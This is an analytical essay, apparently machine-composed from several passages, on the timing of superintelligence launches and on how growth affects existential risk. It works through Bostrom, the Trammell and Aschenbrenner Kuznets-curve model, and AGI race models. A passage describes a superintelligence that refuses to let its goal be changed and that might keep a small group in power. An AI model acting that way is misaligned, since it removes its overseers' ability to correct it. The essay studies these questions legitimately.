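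Faster safety research can lengthen or shorten the best wait before launching superintelligence. With a background hazard of 1%, if the risk of failure falls at only 2% a year, waiting reduces that risk too little to justify the exposure to the background hazard, and humanity should launch immediately. The best wait is a little under four years if the risk falls at 5% a year and eight years at 10%, but only six years at 30%, because research has removed most of the risk by then. So a pessimist who thinks safety research is hopeless and an optimist who thinks it is nearly finished could both favour an early launch. The pessimist's conclusion assumes that the background hazard will never fall by any other means.

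The best wait can change a lot if the background hazard changes over time. If the hazard starts at 0.1% a year but doubles about every seven years, perhaps because weapons become easier to make, the best wait drops from 30 years to about 15. If treaties and vaccines reduce the hazard, the best wait gets longer. In the model, the risk of a failed launch also falls over time whatever people do, though developers racing each other might neglect safety. The model counts only humanity's survival, but people alive today also face ageing and disease while they wait, which Bostrom considered in 2026.

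Yudkowsky's early forecasts show how much the background hazard can affect the case for launching superintelligence early. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo?*, a satirical post on the EA Forum, quotes a message from 1999 in which he gave humanity no more than a 30% chance of survival. He expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, and possibly as early as 2003. He added that he was "not being picky about what kind of Singularity I'll accept", meaning the kind of superhuman intelligence that took over. A 70% chance of extinction spread evenly over the years from 1999 to 2015 implies a hazard of about 7.5% a year. With safety improving at 10% a year, Binder's formula would then justify launching at a 43% risk of failure.

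Yudkowsky's confidence in a safe launch didn't last. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he describes looking back in late 2002 at the AI he had proposed in 1997 and realising how badly it could have gone. An early launch would have exposed humanity to that mistake in order to avoid a war that never happened. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo?* shows that speculative probabilities can make almost any degree of haste look reasonable. It multiplies a one in 10^40 chance of success by 10^52 future lives and concludes that funders should spend $3 quadrillion on friendly AI. The ordering argument doesn't need sums like that, since it only compares chances of survival.

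Individual governments may also see a higher hazard to themselves than humanity faces as a whole. If the hazard to humanity is 0.1% a year, it is best to launch once the risk from launching falls to about 1%. A government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction in a nuclear war would accept a launch risk of 9%. Binder worried that publishing a safety technique might therefore backfire, by making a launch safe enough to tempt such a government but not safe enough for everyone else. In the model, though, the government would launch even without the technique, once the risk fell to 9%. Publishing the technique does harm only if the longer wait without it would have given others time to stop the launch or agree on a stricter standard.

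### Who would use the protection, and for what?

Binder's model treats a safe launch as the end of all danger, but somebody would still have to use the system against the other dangers. *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, an essay on how artificial general intelligence could go wrong, lists several conditions for this. There has to be a plan that would prevent the world's destruction and that early, controllable systems could carry out. A leading organisation has to know the plan and accept it. The organisation also needs enough time to build the system, align it and put it to work. If each of these three conditions had an independent 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all three would be 51%.

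Alignment alone doesn't guarantee that a superintelligence would remove the other dangers, because its developers or users may intend to make money or win a war. In *ASI existential risk: reconsidering alignment as a goal*, the scientist Michael Nielsen argues that the basic danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the power it confers and how much easier it makes dangerous technologies to create. An obedient superintelligence that designed a pathogen for anyone who asked would increase the number of possible attackers. Bostrom's second premise therefore holds only if the system refuses such requests and helps to stop the people making them.

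In 2003, Bostrom wanted more than obedience from a superintelligence. He wanted its top goal to be the good of humanity in general, and he counted a system that served only its creators as a failure. The timing model should include that kind of failure too. Suppose a technically successful launch has a 20% chance of ending in permanent tyranny, whatever the date. With a background hazard of 1%, the best chance of success falls from 84% to 67%. The best launch date stays the same, because waiting doesn't make tyranny less likely. But if better institutions reduced the risk of tyranny at the same pace as research made the launch safer, the best wait would grow from 8 years to about 14.

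Even well-meaning protectors would need alarming powers. To stop a small group from secretly building a replicator, they would have to monitor laboratories everywhere and be able to shut any of them down. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has proposed an "AGI Nanny" to watch over humanity while it develops dangerous technologies. Whoever controlled such a system could use the same powers against political opponents. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence with a clear top goal would refuse to change it, because changing it would make the goal less likely to be achieved. He offered this as a reason to expect a friendly system to stay friendly, but it applies equally to a system built to keep a small group in power.

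Dividing power among several superintelligences would avoid a single ruler but remove much of the protection. In 2014 Bostrom expected superintelligence to end wars, technology races and similar failures of cooperation, at least if it formed a "singleton", which *Superintelligence* defines as a world order with only one effective decision-maker at the highest level. If rival states each had an aligned superintelligence, they could still fight and use their systems to design better weapons. Yudkowsky thought the first system would probably pull far ahead of the rest, in which case one success might protect everyone. If several systems advance together, safety depends on whether a single bad one can cause a global catastrophe.

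Some of the political work also has to come before the technology. Forethought expects some of the dangers to arrive before an aligned superintelligence does, and doubts that a superintelligence could supply every solution, such as agreements to share power. A government that already controlled the only superintelligence would have little reason to sign one. A system that only looked for new pathogens would need far less power and fewer safeguards of this kind, but it wouldn't prevent a war or stop a rival from building a dangerous superintelligence.

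## Can faster growth lower the total risk?

Bostrom's argument depends on one special invention that removes the other dangers. *Existential Risk and Growth* by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the strongest formal case for acceleration, does not rely on such an invention. It argues that speeding up technology as a whole usually lowers the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens, even if every new technology makes the world more dangerous for a while. It combines simple arithmetic about how long humanity spends at each level of technology with an economic explanation of why richer societies would pay more for safety.

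The paper has gone through several revisions. The derivation below follows the December 2024 version. The December 2025 version focuses more than the earlier one on which growth rate minimizes the total risk.

### Passing through danger faster

In the simplest version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the hazard rate, δ(A), depends only on the level of technology, A. A level of technology includes everything people can do at that stage, both dangerous and protective. The hazard rate can rise and fall in any pattern as A increases, as long as it stays above zero. Technology advances without limit and passes through the levels in a fixed order.

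The cumulative risk X is the area under the hazard curve:

X = ∫ δ(A) dt

This adds up the hazard year by year. But technology passes each level exactly once, so one can also add it up level by level. If A rises by Ȧ each year, humanity spends 1/Ȧ years on each unit of progress, and

X = ∫ δ(A) × (1/Ȧ) dA

Each level of technology now contributes risk equal to its hazard multiplied by the time humanity spends there. Acceleration shortens that time without changing the hazard at each level. Moving twice as fast through a range of levels therefore halves the risk from that range, even if the hazard rises throughout.

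Suppose humanity must pass through two dangerous stages to reach a third that is almost perfectly safe. At the ordinary pace, each dangerous stage lasts 50 years, and the annual risk of existential catastrophe is 0.1% in the first and 0.3% in the second.

| Chance of catastrophe | Ordinary pace | Twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| In the first 50 years | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| In the next 50 years, if humanity survives the first 50 | 13.9% | Almost none |
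| Ever | 18.1% | 9.5% |

People in the fast world would face about twice the risk over the first 50 years and might conclude that speed was making them less safe. In slides for a January 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that the danger of growth may be an illusion of this kind. "Illusion" is a little unfair, because the extra danger in those 50 years is real, and they recognise that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow down. Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives in the end would choose the fast world, although people usually treat concern for the long-term future as a reason to go slower.

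Faster growth can lower the total risk only if the gain in technology is permanent. If technology jumps ahead for a few years and then falls back to its old path, humanity has only spent those years at a higher level of technology than it otherwise would have, which adds risk whenever the higher level is more dangerous.

Acceleration may also make no difference to the final outcome. If the hazard never falls towards zero, or falls too slowly, X is infinite, and removing a finite area from it leaves it infinite. So in this model a temporary acceleration either lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens or leaves it at 100%.

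A permanent acceleration can sometimes make the cumulative risk, meaning the yearly hazard added up over all time, finite instead of infinite. Suppose the hazard is 0.1% a year divided by the level of technology, which starts at 1. If technology rises by 0.02 every year, the hazard falls so slowly that the cumulative risk is infinite and catastrophe is eventually certain. If technology grows by a compounding 2% a year, the cumulative risk is 0.05 and humanity has a 95% chance of surviving for ever.

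### Why stopping isn't safe

If technology stops advancing permanently, the hazard stays constant and X, the hazard summed over time, grows without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this by imagining a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard may have been much lower then, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again. If the shock kept recurring, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

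This result applies to permanent stagnation, and the risk accumulates slowly. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity would have an even chance of surviving another 693 years. A ten-year pause at the same hazard would lower the chance of survival by about 1% of its value. The pause would still reduce total risk if it made some later step more than about one percentage point safer. So the certainty of catastrophe under permanent stagnation is a poor argument against a short pause.

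In the 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticise earlier economic models for assuming that stagnation is perfectly safe, which is false if any risky technology already exists. They write of the growth rate that minimises risk that "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive" (quoted in 2PM's *Strategy*, a 2026 business newsletter article). Zero growth makes catastrophe certain in that case, so any growth rate that gives humanity some chance of survival is better.

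That doesn't settle whether the world is now growing too slowly or too quickly. Faster growth makes people both richer and safer until it reaches the risk-minimising rate. Beyond that rate, people have to choose between wealth and safety, because faster growth can add transition risk, for instance if running many dangerous experiments at once is riskier than running them in sequence. 2PM goes further than the paper in concluding that speed is "the only instrument that compresses exposure". In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's fuller model, society can also reduce risk by spending some of its wealth on safety.

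### Why would the future be any safer?

The argument so far gives no reason to expect the hazard to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that if technology has made the world more dangerous up to now, then under the simple model we can have only a "blind hope" that the trend will reverse, so they add policy to the model.

A now measures the most that people could consume with the technology they have, and x is the share of it that they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by banning risky ways of producing things or by paying for protection such as pandemic detection. Actual consumption is C = A × x, and the hazard is

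δ = D × A^α × x^β

where D is a constant. The exponent α measures how strongly technology raises the hazard, and β how strongly restraint lowers it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make α positive, so new technology always makes the world more dangerous if people go on consuming the same share. This is a deliberately pessimistic assumption. They also make β greater than 1, so that the first sacrifices do the most good, and greater than α, so that people can use the gains from new technology to become safer without becoming poorer.

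With α = 1 and β = 2, a society whose technology has just doubled has choices like these:

| What people do with the gains | Consumption | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Consume all of them | Doubles | Doubles |
| Keep the hazard steady | Rises by 41% | Unchanged |
| Keep consumption steady | Unchanged | Halves |

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that β is greater than α. Trammell and Aschenbrenner defend it by pointing out that if it were false, people could avoid catastrophe only by letting their consumption shrink to nothing, which would destroy civilisation anyway. The speed of growth would then make no difference to whether humanity survives. But this defence works only if α and β never change. If safety measures are weak now and will improve as people gain experience, how soon the dangerous technologies arrive could matter a great deal. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example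 in which safety improves on a fixed timetable and acceleration makes catastrophe certain.

In the main model, a planner chooses x at every moment to make people as well off as possible, giving the future less weight than the present. The planner compares the consumption people would give up for a little more safety with the value of the future that safety would protect. As people get richer, losing another 1% of consumption matters less to them, while protecting the future matters more because a catastrophe would end better lives.

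While people are poor, the planner sacrifices nothing for safety, so x stays at 1 and the hazard rises with technology. As people get richer, the future becomes more valuable and extra consumption matters less, until sacrifices are worth making. If people then give up consumption quickly enough, the hazard falls even though each new technology is more dangerous than the last. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve". Economists have proposed a similar curve for pollution, which gets worse as a country industrialises and then improves once its people are rich enough to care about clean air.

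Faster growth helps in two ways here. It shortens the time at each level, as before, and people who expect it can become more careful in advance because they have a better future to lose. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a study of whether science is worth its dangers, discusses several economic models in which societies put more weight on safety as they grow richer, and describes them as consistent with the data. But such data can only come from dangers that people have survived, and the model depends on the pattern also holding for dangers that would kill everyone.

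On this curve, people spend nothing on safety until the hazard peaks. That is clearly unrealistic, since governments already regulate dangerous technologies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that a small change to the hazard formula would let safety spending begin while the hazard was still rising, without changing the long-run outcome.

### How quickly extra wealth must lose its value

Whether the hazard falls fast enough to keep X finite depends on a number γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a standard formula for how well off a person is at consumption C:

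u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ)

When γ is 1, they use the logarithm of C instead. Giving up 1% of consumption lowers a person's utility by about 0.01 × C^(1−γ). If consumption quadruples, that loss halves when γ is 1.5, stays the same when γ is 1, and doubles when γ is 0.5.

Once safety spending has begun, the best policy makes the benefit of consuming slightly more equal to the harm from the extra risk:

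C^(1−γ) = β × δ × v

where v is the expected value of humanity's future. Rearranging gives the hazard:

δ = C^(1−γ) / (β × v)

What happens next depends on γ:

- If γ is above 1, there is a ceiling on how well off people can be, so v levels off. C^(1−γ) keeps shrinking as consumption grows. The hazard therefore falls exponentially, X is finite, and humanity can survive.
- If γ is exactly 1, v keeps growing slowly and the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time. That is too slow. With the other numbers from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the chance of survival eventually halves every time t doubles.
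- If γ is below 1, v grows as fast as C^(1−γ), the hazard settles at a level above zero, and catastrophe is certain.

If γ is above 1, even a planner who cares little about the distant future gives humanity a chance of survival, because safety becomes so cheap relative to everything else that even a fairly selfish society buys a lot of it. The planner's patience affects how large that chance is, but not whether there is one. Making people permanently richer by some proportion has roughly the same effect on policy as reducing the planner's discount rate by a similar proportion.

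Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 as a central estimate of γ from macroeconomics. Such estimates come from people's behaviour at familiar incomes, but the result holds only if γ stays above 1 at incomes thousands of times higher. That may be true when people spend their income on food or furniture, but it is less clear for a society that can buy longer lives. *AI acceleration* describes work by Charles Jones, who finds that people might accept more risk from AI if it could help them live longer, and many transhumanists hope technology will let people live much longer.

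If γ is below 1, acceleration can do harm even though the probability of eventual catastrophe is 100% either way. With γ at 0.5 and the simulation's other numbers, growth would raise the hazard from today's 0.1% a year to about 0.5%, giving civilisation an expected lifespan of 200 years. If growth stopped now, the hazard would stay at 0.1% and the expected lifespan would be 1,000 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life in this way.

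Growth also has to continue at a good pace. If technology rises only as a power of time, t^k, their formula with the simulation's numbers makes survival possible only when k is greater than 5. Steady growth of 2% a year is fast enough, but over a thousand years it would make technology nearly 500 million times more productive. If some physical limit ended growth at that point, the hazard would stop falling and catastrophe would again be certain eventually. On the simulation's numbers, though, the hazard would by then be about 0.003% a year, and humanity could expect to last more than 30,000 years longer.

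### A simulation of the next few centuries

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the curve with a simulation that starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Year 75 stands for the present. Technology grows by 2% a year, the planner discounts the future at 2% a year, α is 1, β is 2 and γ is 1.5. They set today's hazard at about 0.1% a year to match a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern's review of climate change. The EA Forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* explains that economists use such figures to discount the future because humanity might not survive to see it. Stern's figure is more an assumption than a measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century implies a hazard nearly twice as high as Stern's.

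In the simulation, the hazard rises to a peak of just under 0.2% a year around year 100, then declines. Humanity's chance of surviving forever, measured from the present, is about 65%.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner then suppose that technology leaps forward ten years overnight. The leap removes the next ten years from the hazard curve, so the cumulative risk falls by

0.001 × ∫ e^(0.02t) dt from 0 to 10 = 0.05 × (e^0.2 − 1) ≈ 0.011

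This multiplies the chance of survival by about 1.011, raising it from 65% to 65.7%. A gain of 0.7 percentage points is large when the survival of humanity is at stake, but a one-off 1.1% chance of catastrophe from making the leap would cancel it. Someone who thinks that hurrying superintelligence would add more risk than that can accept the whole simulation and still oppose hurrying the leap.

If growth doubled permanently, from 2% to 4% a year, humanity would spend half as long at every level, and its chance of survival would rise to at least 81%. Halving the hazard at every level through better safety measures, without any change in growth, would also raise the chance of survival to about 81%.

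The simulated time of perils also lasts for centuries. In the long run the hazard falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. More than nine-tenths of the remaining cumulative risk comes after the peak, and the hazard doesn't drop below 1% a century until more than six centuries after the peak. On these numbers, the quality of safety policy over the next few hundred years matters far more than reaching the peak a decade sooner.

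### Is the time of perils real?

Aschenbrenner (2020) introduced the existential risk Kuznets curve in a paper written at Columbia University. In the paper's model, society divides its workers and scientists between making consumer goods and making safety. The hazard rises with the output of consumer goods and falls with the output of safety. Aschenbrenner summarised the paper for a general audience in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*, writing that "it is growth that leads to safety".

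But in Aschenbrenner's model, catastrophe may be unavoidable if the danger grows much faster with the size of the economy than safety work can reduce it. Whether this is true of the real world depends on exponents that nobody knows how to measure, and which the model holds constant over time. If safety research is weak today but will be powerful later, someone who measured the exponents today would wrongly conclude that catastrophe was unavoidable. The model also leaves out the order in which particular technologies arrive and the strength of the institutions that manage them.

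*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) examines the curve as part of a broader argument about whether people who think existential risk is very high should also think that reducing it is overwhelmingly valuable. If the risk is 20% in every century, the expected value of the future is only four times that of one century of human life. Removing all of this century's risk would then add only one century's worth of value, because the risk would return to 20% in the next century.

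The calculation changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose existential risk is 20% in each of the next two centuries and 0.01% per century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is then worth 160 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries instead, the same cut is worth about three centuries. So the case for making existential risk an overwhelming priority depends on a time of perils that is short and followed by very low risk.

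Thorstad found little argument for such a period. People who think the risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and future technology will be more powerful still. Carl Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser, but Thorstad complained that neither explained how this would cut the risk so steeply. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord estimates the total natural risk this century at only one in 10,000. Thorstad set aside the argument that AI could end the time of perils because it raised too many questions for one paper, so his criticism doesn't address Bostrom's case for superintelligence.

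He thought the Kuznets curve was probably the best argument, but had two doubts about it. One was that consumption drives the risk in Aschenbrenner's model, whereas people who worry about engineered pathogens and AI blame technology. The results might change if technology drove the risk instead, because the same technology is also used to produce safety, and safety technology can be dangerous. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids could also steer one towards Earth.

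He also doubted the model's assumption that society spends the right amount on safety. Protection from existential risk benefits every country, so each would prefer the others to pay for it. Politicians also face elections long before most of the benefits arrive. Thorstad pointed to climate change, where growing wealth may prevent the most extreme warming but won't come fast enough to prevent irresponsible levels of harm.

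Trammell and Aschenbrenner still use the Kuznets curve to defend the time of perils, and they believe their newer model withstands his criticism. The model resolves most of his first doubt, because technology now raises the hazard directly through A^α. But giving up consumption always makes people safer in the new model, so it still can't represent safety measures that backfire.

They have no similar answer to the second doubt. They cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that real policy on existential risk is far from optimal, and accept that bad policy could weaken or reverse their result. They add that slowing technology would lower the total risk only if the policy failure were severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth.

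The simulation can show how much damage a failure of cooperation might do. Suppose twenty equal countries each cause a twentieth of the hazard, and each government ignores deaths abroad. Every government then gives safety only a twentieth of the weight it deserves. With the other numbers unchanged, safety spending begins about 110 years later, the hazard peaks at about 1.6% a year, and humanity's chance of survival drops from 65% to roughly 2%. A ten-year leap forward would raise that chance by only about 0.02 percentage points, while cooperation would raise it by more than 60.

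Even this may be too optimistic. Besides spending too little on safety, governments pay for dangerous weapons, such as nuclear arsenals, that a single planner for the whole world would have no reason to build. They do this because they fear each other, and getting richer doesn't remove that fear.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of economic growth under advanced AI, also says that a lack of coordination could prevent the curve from turning down. It includes scenarios in which the hazard keeps rising as people consume more. In one, exponential growth in consumption adds a constant amount to the hazard every year, so catastrophe is certain and faster growth brings it sooner.

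### What the result means for regulation

Trammell and Aschenbrenner caution that their result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies. In their model, growth lowers the risk largely because it brings severe regulation sooner. They mention Andreessen's response to calls for heavy regulation of AI, which could be read as the view that x should never fall far below 1, and write that their paper gives no reason to hold that view.

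*AI acceleration* concluded from the same paper that slowing AI may be "the biggest risk of all". But a rule against a dangerous use of AI is a reduction in x, which the model's planner may well choose. Trammell and Aschenbrenner would still reject a broad attempt to hold back growth, because they favour safety measures that are well targeted and do little to slow general technological progress.

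The regulation in the simulation is far stricter than anything governments now impose. A century after the hazard peaks, people give up about 70% of what they could consume to stay safe, but they are still about twice as rich as they were at the peak.

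## When does faster progress raise the total risk?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic result depends on the assumptions that danger comes from the level of technology humanity has reached and that everything affecting safety advances together. Without these assumptions, faster progress can leave the total risk unchanged or increase it. The danger may come from the act of inventing, or safety may improve at a rate that faster research doesn't change. Rivalry may stop governments and companies from taking the precautions a sensible planner would. And safety research may need time that faster progress takes away.

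### Danger in the act of inventing

In a 2019 paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are inventions that help people. A black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that draws it, and nobody can put it back. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing itself. He defines devastation as at least the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. This threshold is far below an existential catastrophe, so his hypothesis could be true even if humanity's survival were never in doubt.

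In the simplest version of the urn, every draw has the same chance of producing a black ball, so speed doesn't change the total risk. Drawing faster only brings the danger sooner, as a commenter pointed out in the online discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. People could avoid it only if they stopped drawing or learned to recognise black balls by touch.

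Maxwell Tabarrok, who defends open-ended technological progress, replied to Bostrom that balls can change colour. For example, a new virus is less dangerous if a vaccine against it already exists. Tabarrok assumes that every black ball has at least one antidote somewhere in the urn, so a black ball is dangerous only if it is drawn before an antidote. On that assumption, drawing several balls at once can make people safer. If the urn holds one black ball and its antidote, drawing them one at a time gives a 50% chance of disaster, but drawing both together is safe.

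The advantage shrinks quickly in a larger urn. If the black ball and its antidote are among 100 balls, drawing ten at a time only lowers the chance that the black ball comes out first from 50% to about 45%. And if there are ten black balls, each with a single antidote, someone drawing one ball at a time has about a one in a thousand chance of drawing every antidote before its black ball. If black balls destroyed civilisation at once, humanity would have little hope of surviving at any realistic speed of progress.

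Tabarrok has a better case when a black ball leaves people some time to respond. Drawing faster then shortens the wait for an antidote, and the danger behaves like a state risk. But this only helps if an antidote exists. Tabarrok thinks one almost certainly does, because white balls outnumber black ones by perhaps 500 million to one. That ratio shows that black balls are rare, but it doesn't show that any white ball would counteract them. It also comes from a history in which no invention has destroyed civilisation, and people could not have survived to observe any other kind.

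Tabarrok also doubts that governments could block the black balls without losing antidotes too. If they banned using lasers to enrich uranium, companies making fuel for power stations would obey, but North Korea probably wouldn't.

### How the danger grows with speed

Trammell and Aschenbrenner combine the urn with their earlier model by letting the hazard depend on the speed of progress, Ȧ, as well as on the level of technology, A:

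δ = D × A^α × Ȧ^ζ × x^β

D, α, β and x mean the same as before, so x is still the share of potential consumption that people don't give up for safety. The new exponent, ζ, measures how strongly the yearly hazard rises with speed. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the time spent at each level of technology, so the risk from a given stretch of progress is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1).

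Suppose a stretch of progress carries a 9.5% chance of catastrophe at the ordinary pace, and people don't change their safety policy when they speed up.

| ζ | Yearly hazard at twice the speed | Chance of catastrophe over the same progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | 4.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as high | 6.8% |
| 1 | Twice as high | 9.5% |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times as high | 13.2% |
| 2 | Four times as high | 18.1% |

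When ζ is 0, all the danger is state risk. When ζ is 1, each experiment carries its own risk however many others are running, as in Bostrom's urn and Jones's Russian roulette. When ζ is above 1, running experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after another, perhaps because the people who check them are overstretched. Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't estimate ζ, so we can't tell from their model which row describes the real world.

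If ζ is above zero, the safest choice in this model is to stop completely, because a civilisation that stops never takes the later steps. Slowing down can be worse than speeding up, because the civilisation still takes every step and, if ζ is below 1, accumulates more risk on the way.

We also don't know how much of today's danger comes from developing new technology. In the discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, one critic used Ord's estimates to suggest that halting growth now would cut the chance of catastrophe this century from about 19% to somewhere between 0.3% and 4%. A defender of the model replied that most of Ord's figure comes from technologies that don't exist yet. If today's hazard is 1% a century, the defender wrote, stopping research might reduce it only to 0.8%, because most of it comes from things like existing nuclear arsenals. Both think a world with today's technology would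 face a risk of very roughly 1% a century, so they disagree less than they seem to. The critic assumes a halt would prevent the risk from future inventions, which is right if the halt is permanent but wrong if it only postpones them.

When both kinds of danger are present, there can be a safest speed, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner write in the 2025 passage that 2PM quotes. The defender's figures can illustrate this. Suppose four-fifths of today's hazard is state risk and the other fifth comes from current research and grows with the square of its speed. If s is the pace compared with today's, the risk per unit of progress, also compared with today's, is

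0.8 / s + 0.2 × s

If research causes one-fifth of today's hazard, doubling the pace of progress lowers the total risk by one-fifth. At four times today's pace, the total risk is back to its current level, and going any faster raises it above that level. If research instead causes four-fifths of the hazard, the safest speed is half of today's. Someone who accepts all of the theory may therefore still not know whether to speed up, because the answer depends on how much of the hazard research causes.

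### How policy moves the threshold

People may respond to a more dangerous pace by spending more on safety. Once such spending has begun, and if policy is optimal, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a brief acceleration lowers the total risk as long as

ζ < 1 + β / (γ − 1)

Here β measures how effective sacrifices are, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With the values used in the simulation, β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the threshold rises from 1 to 5. If γ is 3 instead, it rises only to 2, because each cut in consumption hurts more and people stop cutting sooner. Before safety spending begins, the threshold stays at 1.

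In a world where ζ is 2, doubling the speed of progress would quadruple the yearly hazard and double the total risk if people did nothing. But the planner responds by cutting consumption to about 57% of what it would have been, which brings the hazard down to 1.3 times its original value. Since humanity now spends half as long at each level of technology, the total risk falls by about a third.

Few governments would cut consumption by 43% to make faster research safe. The formula also assumes that one sacrifice protects people from every experiment under way. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say this is reasonable for wastewater monitoring, which can detect an outbreak early however many biological experiments are running. But each laboratory needs its own safety equipment, so the assumption isn't reasonable there. They acknowledge that their formula exaggerates the savings from dealing with several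 dangers at once, and they expect that in other plausible models policy would not make acceleration safe.

### When safety keeps its own timetable

Some protections may improve with the passing years and not with technology or wealth. A treaty takes time to negotiate, for example, and rivals need time to learn whether they can trust each other. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an extreme example, in which the hazard t years from now is

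δ = A × (1 + t)^−2

Technology makes the world more dangerous, while safety measures improve on a fixed schedule. If technology grows as A = (1 + t)^k, the hazard becomes (1 + t)^(k−2). When k is below 1, the cumulative risk is

X = 1 / (1 − k)

which is finite, so humanity has some chance of surviving for ever. When k is 1 or more, the cumulative risk is infinite and catastrophe is eventually certain. Raising k from just below 1 to just above it therefore takes survival from possible to impossible.

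The hazard in this formula starts at 1 a year, which is unrealistically high. Dividing it by ten changes the chances of survival but not the value of k at which survival becomes impossible.

| Growth of technology, k | Chance of surviving the first 100 years | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no growth) | 91% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 69% | 37% |
| 1 | 63% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 16% | 0% |

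The hazard falls from year to year in every row, but when k is 1.5 it doesn't fall fast enough. Stagnation makes catastrophe certain in the state-risk model, but here it gives the best chance of survival because safety improves even without technological progress.

Few protections would depend strictly on calendar time. If technology also brings some protection of its own, so that the hazard grows only with the square root of A, humanity can survive at any k below 2. But the threshold disappears only if this protection grows at least as fast as the danger. Supporters of acceleration therefore need to show that slower kinds of protection, such as laws and agreements, either speed up too or don't matter much.

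Besides scenarios in which the hazard keeps rising, *The Economics of p(doom)* includes one in which it rises with consumption towards a fixed ceiling. Faster growth brings humanity to that ceiling sooner. If the ceiling is 0.5% a year, humanity can expect to survive about another 200 years after reaching it. Further growth during that time raises consumption but does not reduce the hazard.

### When rivals make the decisions

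Carl Shulman, who studies existential risk, responded to the draft that Aschenbrenner had posted online as leopold (2019). A commenter there quoted him as arguing that fear of falling behind rivals leads countries to spend money on dangerous things, however much they already consume.

Whether growth helps then depends on whether it also ends the rivalry sooner. Suppose the hazard is 0.1% a year today, rises with technology at 2% a year, and disappears when the rivals reach a settlement fifty years from now. The chance of catastrophe before the settlement is about 8%. If technology grows at 4% a year and the settlement still takes fifty years, the chance rises to 15%, because the rivals spend those years with more dangerous weapons. If faster growth also halves the wait for a settlement, the chance falls to 4%. Shulman's objection removes one reason to expect an earlier settlement, namely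 that richer people care more about safety. Growth could still help in other ways, such as by giving the rivals better ways to check that each is keeping its promises.

Companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work, face a similar problem. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first but leaves less for safety. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, they put more into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

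Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which firms race even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off. This can be rational. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that costs every firm 100, and otherwise gives the winner a prize of 10. The winner loses 12 on average, but a firm that lets its rival win loses 20 on average, because it faces the same risk of disaster without a chance at the prize. So both firms race, although both would prefer that nobody built AGI.

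In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. So a policy that slows firms down could backfire if it took resources away from safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that several other measures can help in some circumstances, including mergers, ways for firms to commit themselves to caution, and a cautious public developer. In their simple model, however, each firm chooses only once how to divide its resources, as Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. A real firm could change course after seeing a rival's progress or a frightening accident.

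### When safety research needs time

Gan's own models, published in November 2026, follow AI development month by month. They begin with an AI that fully automates software engineering and end with one that outperforms the best human experts at almost all intellectual tasks. At full speed, this progression takes 18 months. Throughout, a company divides its computing power among serving customers, research into stronger AI, and safety research, which normally gets 5%.

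The monthly hazard is

λ = [h(F) + c(F) × Ḟ] × exp(−S)

F is the capability of the best AI, on a scale from 0 to 1. The term h(F) is the state risk of having such an AI in use, and c(F) × Ḟ is the risk of moving to a stronger one. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both risks. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard of every later system.

In the scenario that Gan (2026) uses in *Agreements Have a Clock*, full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Suppose the company stops work on stronger AI for 12 months at the start but keeps up its safety research. Gan's numbers then give the following calculation:

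1. The 75% chance means a cumulative hazard of 1.386, as before.
2. Safety research adds 0.0861 to S each month, so the pause adds 12 × 0.0861 = 1.033. This multiplies all later hazards by exp(−1.033), or 0.356.
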